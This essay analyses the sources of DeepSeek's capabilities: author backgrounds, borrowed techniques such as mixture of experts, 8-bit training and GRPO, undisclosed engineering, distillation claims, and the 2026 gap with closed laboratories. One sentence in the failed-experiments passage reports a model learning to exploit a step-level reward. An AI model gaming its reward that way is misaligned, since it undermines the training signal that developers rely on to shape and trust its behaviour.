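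Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, tested the catalogue on 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. They found that it did not reliably separate people with identical names. One entry for "Zhang, Zhiguo" listed three unrelated sets of institutions, probably belonging to three people.

Errors of this kind can attribute a foreign career to someone who never left China, so the share of purely Chinese careers may be higher than 55 per cent. Other errors can inflate the share. The catalogue can omit a foreign degree or internship that led to no publication, and it may list someone who trained at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing as having only Chinese experience.

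The rise in American experience between the two editions may not be real either. In 2025, half of the 28 core authors with known affiliations had worked only in China, compared with 10 of the 31 core authors in the update. Anyone credited on all seven papers must also have been on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people. The difference more likely comes from changes in the catalogue than from several of them taking posts abroad within a year.

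The author lists also include people who did not design the models. Of the 197 people credited on the V3 paper, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance.

Despite these problems, the study makes it hard to argue that DeepSeek depended mainly on returnees. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an opinion piece, argues that many leading Chinese researchers earned doctorates at Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon and took "the tacit art of doing research" home. That fits Yang Zhilin of Moonshot better than it fits DeepSeek, since Zegart and Johnston's list links two DeepSeek authors to Stanford, one to Carnegie Mellon and none to MIT. A few returnees could still have brought something important, so what the models contain is also relevant.

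### What V3 and R1 took from published work

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024, and trained R1 from the same base model. Much of the models' low cost and capability came from three techniques.

A mixture of experts divides parts of a network into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so a large model does only a fraction of the calculation for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. In most layers, a router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one shared expert handles every token.

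Google researchers published this approach for language models in 2017 and had applied it to much larger models by 2021. The router tends to overuse a few experts, which leaves the chips holding the others idle. Developers usually added a penalty during training to spread the work, but a large penalty makes the model worse.

DeepSeek solved this by adjusting the router's choices directly. The router gives expert *i* a score *s*ᵢ for each token, and DeepSeek adds a correction *b*ᵢ. The router then picks the experts with the highest *s*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ. After each training step, DeepSeek lowers *b*ᵢ slightly for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The correction affects only which experts the router picks, and the original score *s*ᵢ still determines how much each one contributes. DeepSeek had also introduced smaller, more specialised experts and the shared expert in earlier work.

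Low-precision training uses fewer bits for each number so that chips can calculate faster. DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy calculation with 8 bits per number instead of the usual 16, which in theory doubles the speed. Chip companies had proposed 8-bit formats by 2022, and Microsoft researchers had trained language models with them in 2023, but few teams had made the method work for large models.

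The main problem with training in 8-bit numbers is rounding. One unusually large number can force all the numbers scaled with it to be rounded more coarsely. Nvidia's H800 chips also kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit results, and in one of DeepSeek's tests the error reached nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek reduced these errors by scaling numbers in small groups and moving the running total into a more precise format after every 128 additions. It first tried this on two smaller models, where training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

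In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model attempts problems with known solutions, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. OpenAI researchers published the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in 2017 and described its use in training a language model assistant in 2022. PPO normally uses a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out.

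DeepSeek's own algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it published in 2024, does without the second network by comparing a model's answers with one another. For R1, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer received a score:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of all rewards) / standard deviation of all rewards

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely.

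*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, although DeepSeek had not first shown it worked examples of reasoning. OpenAI had revealed that o1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning but had not published the training procedure. GRPO was a smaller advance, because in DeepSeek's tests PPO did nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage was that it needed less memory and tuning.

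DeepSeek also borrowed more recent ideas. In 2024, Meta researchers proposed training models to predict several tokens ahead instead of one, and DeepSeek adapted the idea for V3 within months. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that DeepSeek did not report how much training time this added. The company kept the method unchanged in V4, its 2026 model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 also uses a simple way of assigning tokens to experts that researchers at Facebook, now Meta, published in 2021.

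American export law does not control published research, so it could not have kept any of these borrowed ideas from DeepSeek. DeepSeek also did not need to hire the people who invented them.

### What the papers did not supply

Besides the published ideas, DeepSeek needed engineering skill, data and experience of failure to build V3, and it has disclosed these less fully than its algorithms.

| Ingredient | What DeepSeek disclosed | What another team would still need |
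|---|---|---|
| Cluster engineering | How it divided and scheduled the work | Practice in running thousands of chips and fixing faults |
| Training text | 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, with more mathematics and code than before | The sources, their proportions and the filters |
| Reasoning problems | Numbers by subject, such as 26,000 in mathematics, and how it checked answers | The full collection of problems |
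| Failed experiments | Two rejected ways of training a reasoning model | The many other failures |

Much of the cluster engineering dealt with DeepSeek's own hardware. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's chip made with slower connections for the Chinese market. Data moved about three times as fast within a group of eight chips as between groups. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts in at most four groups and scheduled the transfers to overlap with calculation. It wrote its own training software to do this. An engineer arriving from an American laboratory with faster connections might never have had to solve this problem. DeepSeek itself removed the four-group limit in V4.

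DeepSeek describes its training text in only a few paragraphs. The R1 paper covers reasoning problems at much greater length, with examples and instructions for preparing them. Nature later published a version of the paper, and in a response titled *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, one reader complained that even this paper had gaps in what it disclosed.

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, but this covers only the official run, not earlier research or experiments with architectures, algorithms and data, so it leaves out most of the failures. Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates that the true computing cost was nearer half a billion dollars. During the official run, DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved version of V3, whereas Hugging Face restarted its model after a trillion tokens. DeepSeek had already trained several large models and had probably made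 many of its mistakes on those.

DeepSeek did publish two failed attempts. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company tried rewarding each step of the model's reasoning, but steps are hard to define and the model learned to exploit the reward. It also tried searching through many possible continuations of an answer (Monte Carlo tree search), but could not train a good enough guide for the search. A rival could save time by reading about these attempts.

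It is unclear where DeepSeek got the rest of the know-how it needed. Some came from its own practice, and some staff may have brought experience from American universities or companies. The R1 paper names the people responsible for particular advances but does not explain where they learned their skills.

### How DeepSeek's methods spread

Know-how has also spread from DeepSeek to others. Moonshot started Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3's architecture, and anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and study or change them.

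Researchers have already used those weights to improve on DeepSeek's work. *DeepSearch* (2025) started from a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and combined GRPO with the kind of tree search that DeepSeek had abandoned. It reports that 50 further training steps raised the model's average score on six mathematics tests from 49 to 63 per cent, while ordinary training took 325 steps to reach 62 per cent. The researchers tried tree search despite DeepSeek's account of its failure, but they used a much smaller model than R1, so DeepSeek may still have been right to drop it.

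*Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes another use, in which outsiders combined the weights of DeepSeek's models to make new ones without training them from scratch. By then DeepSeek had released six models with the V3 architecture.

American companies can learn from DeepSeek too. In the Hoover Institution interview *China's AI Breakthrough*, Zegart argued that DeepSeek's openness lets others modify and replicate its work, and that the closed approach of most American companies is a failing strategy. Closed laboratories rarely disclose what they borrow, so outsiders cannot tell how much they gained.

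### The gap in 2026

In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed very close to o1. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2 per cent for o1, but trailed o1 by 71.5 to 75.7 on a test of graduate-level science. On the 2025 AIME, held after R1's training, R1 solved 11.3 of 15 problems on average and o1 solved 12. DeepSeek took some of o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty using the model from mainland China. A paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) working group calls R1 "near-frontier".

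In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. DeepSeek claimed that V4, released in April 2026, rivalled the leading American systems, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

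The gap depends on the task, and both estimates may understate it. Companies can tune models to well-known tests, and American laboratories may have stronger unreleased models. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners.

Even an exact figure for the gap would not show how much know-how Chinese laboratories lack, because performance also depends on chips. Suppose a follower has a quarter of the leader's computing power, and better methods halve the computation needed every eight months, as the RAND researchers estimate. Using the same methods as the leader, the follower would need two halvings, or 16 months, to match the leader's present model. If the actual gap is three months, something else must account for the 13-month difference. The follower may have better methods, may have trained on answers from the leader's model, or may do unusually well on the tests used.

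Worse methods could produce the same gap between two companies with equal chips. DeepSeek's experience makes the two causes even harder to separate, since some of its best engineering was a response to slow connections between chips.

### Distillation and DeepSeek's reply

Distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's output, requires neither published methods nor staff hired from other developers. After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that in 2026 the White House's science and technology office accused foreign organisations, mainly Chinese ones, of large-scale efforts to extract knowledge from American models.

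In the R1 paper, DeepSeek said that V3's base model had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it had not deliberately included text from OpenAI's models in the final part of this training. But it acknowledged that some web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. This reply is plausible because such text is common online, but outsiders cannot check it without the training data. It also covers the base model more than the later training that turned V3 into an assistant.

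In DeepSeek's experiments, a small model gained much more from distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, than from the method that produced the stronger model. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning models. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME after this training, while the same base model scored 47 per cent after reinforcement learning without R1's examples.

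Copying a closed model would probably have been less effective, because DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning and OpenAI does not show users o1's reasoning. But the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax outnumber DeepSeek's examples by about 16 to one. Even if many were useless, the alleged extraction could have mattered.

### When leading laboratories publish less

Supporters of tighter controls on people can object that DeepSeek benefited from an openness that has since declined. If leading laboratories no longer publish their best methods, their rivals will have to hire people who know those methods or steal the files.

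The origins of the techniques DeepSeek used partly support this. The main ideas it borrowed from Google and OpenAI date from 2017 to 2022, while those from 2023 and 2024 came from Microsoft and Meta. Meta then released Llama 4 in 2025 without a technical report. DeepSeek's table comparing R1 with its competitors gives the architecture and size of V3 and R1 but leaves them blank for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1, because their developers had not disclosed them.

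This is limited evidence, because new ideas take time to test and a 2024 model would naturally draw on older papers. The low transparency scores for training data are more direct evidence of secrecy, but they do not measure how many useful methods companies have stopped publishing.

Secrecy also did not protect o1 for long. OpenAI previewed the model in September 2024, and about four months later DeepSeek released R1 with a detailed account of how to train a reasoning model. DeepSeek had already published GRPO before o1 appeared, so it may have had most of what it needed by then. A follower can thus work out a method that a leading American laboratory keeps secret and publish it. A rival that hired someone who already knew the method would gain only the months before publication.

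That depends on followers continuing to publish. DeepSeek still described its architecture in detail for V4, but a company that catches up has more to lose by explaining how. China's travel restrictions suggest that its government already considers some unpublished knowledge worth guarding.

R1 is also a biased example, because the public learns about a secret method only when someone else discovers it. A leading laboratory may have methods that no outsider has found, and these would not appear in any paper or in comparisons like this one. A rival could learn them most quickly by hiring a departing employee. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that a capable team can get close to the frontier without many such employees, but it cannot show how much faster the team would have moved with them.
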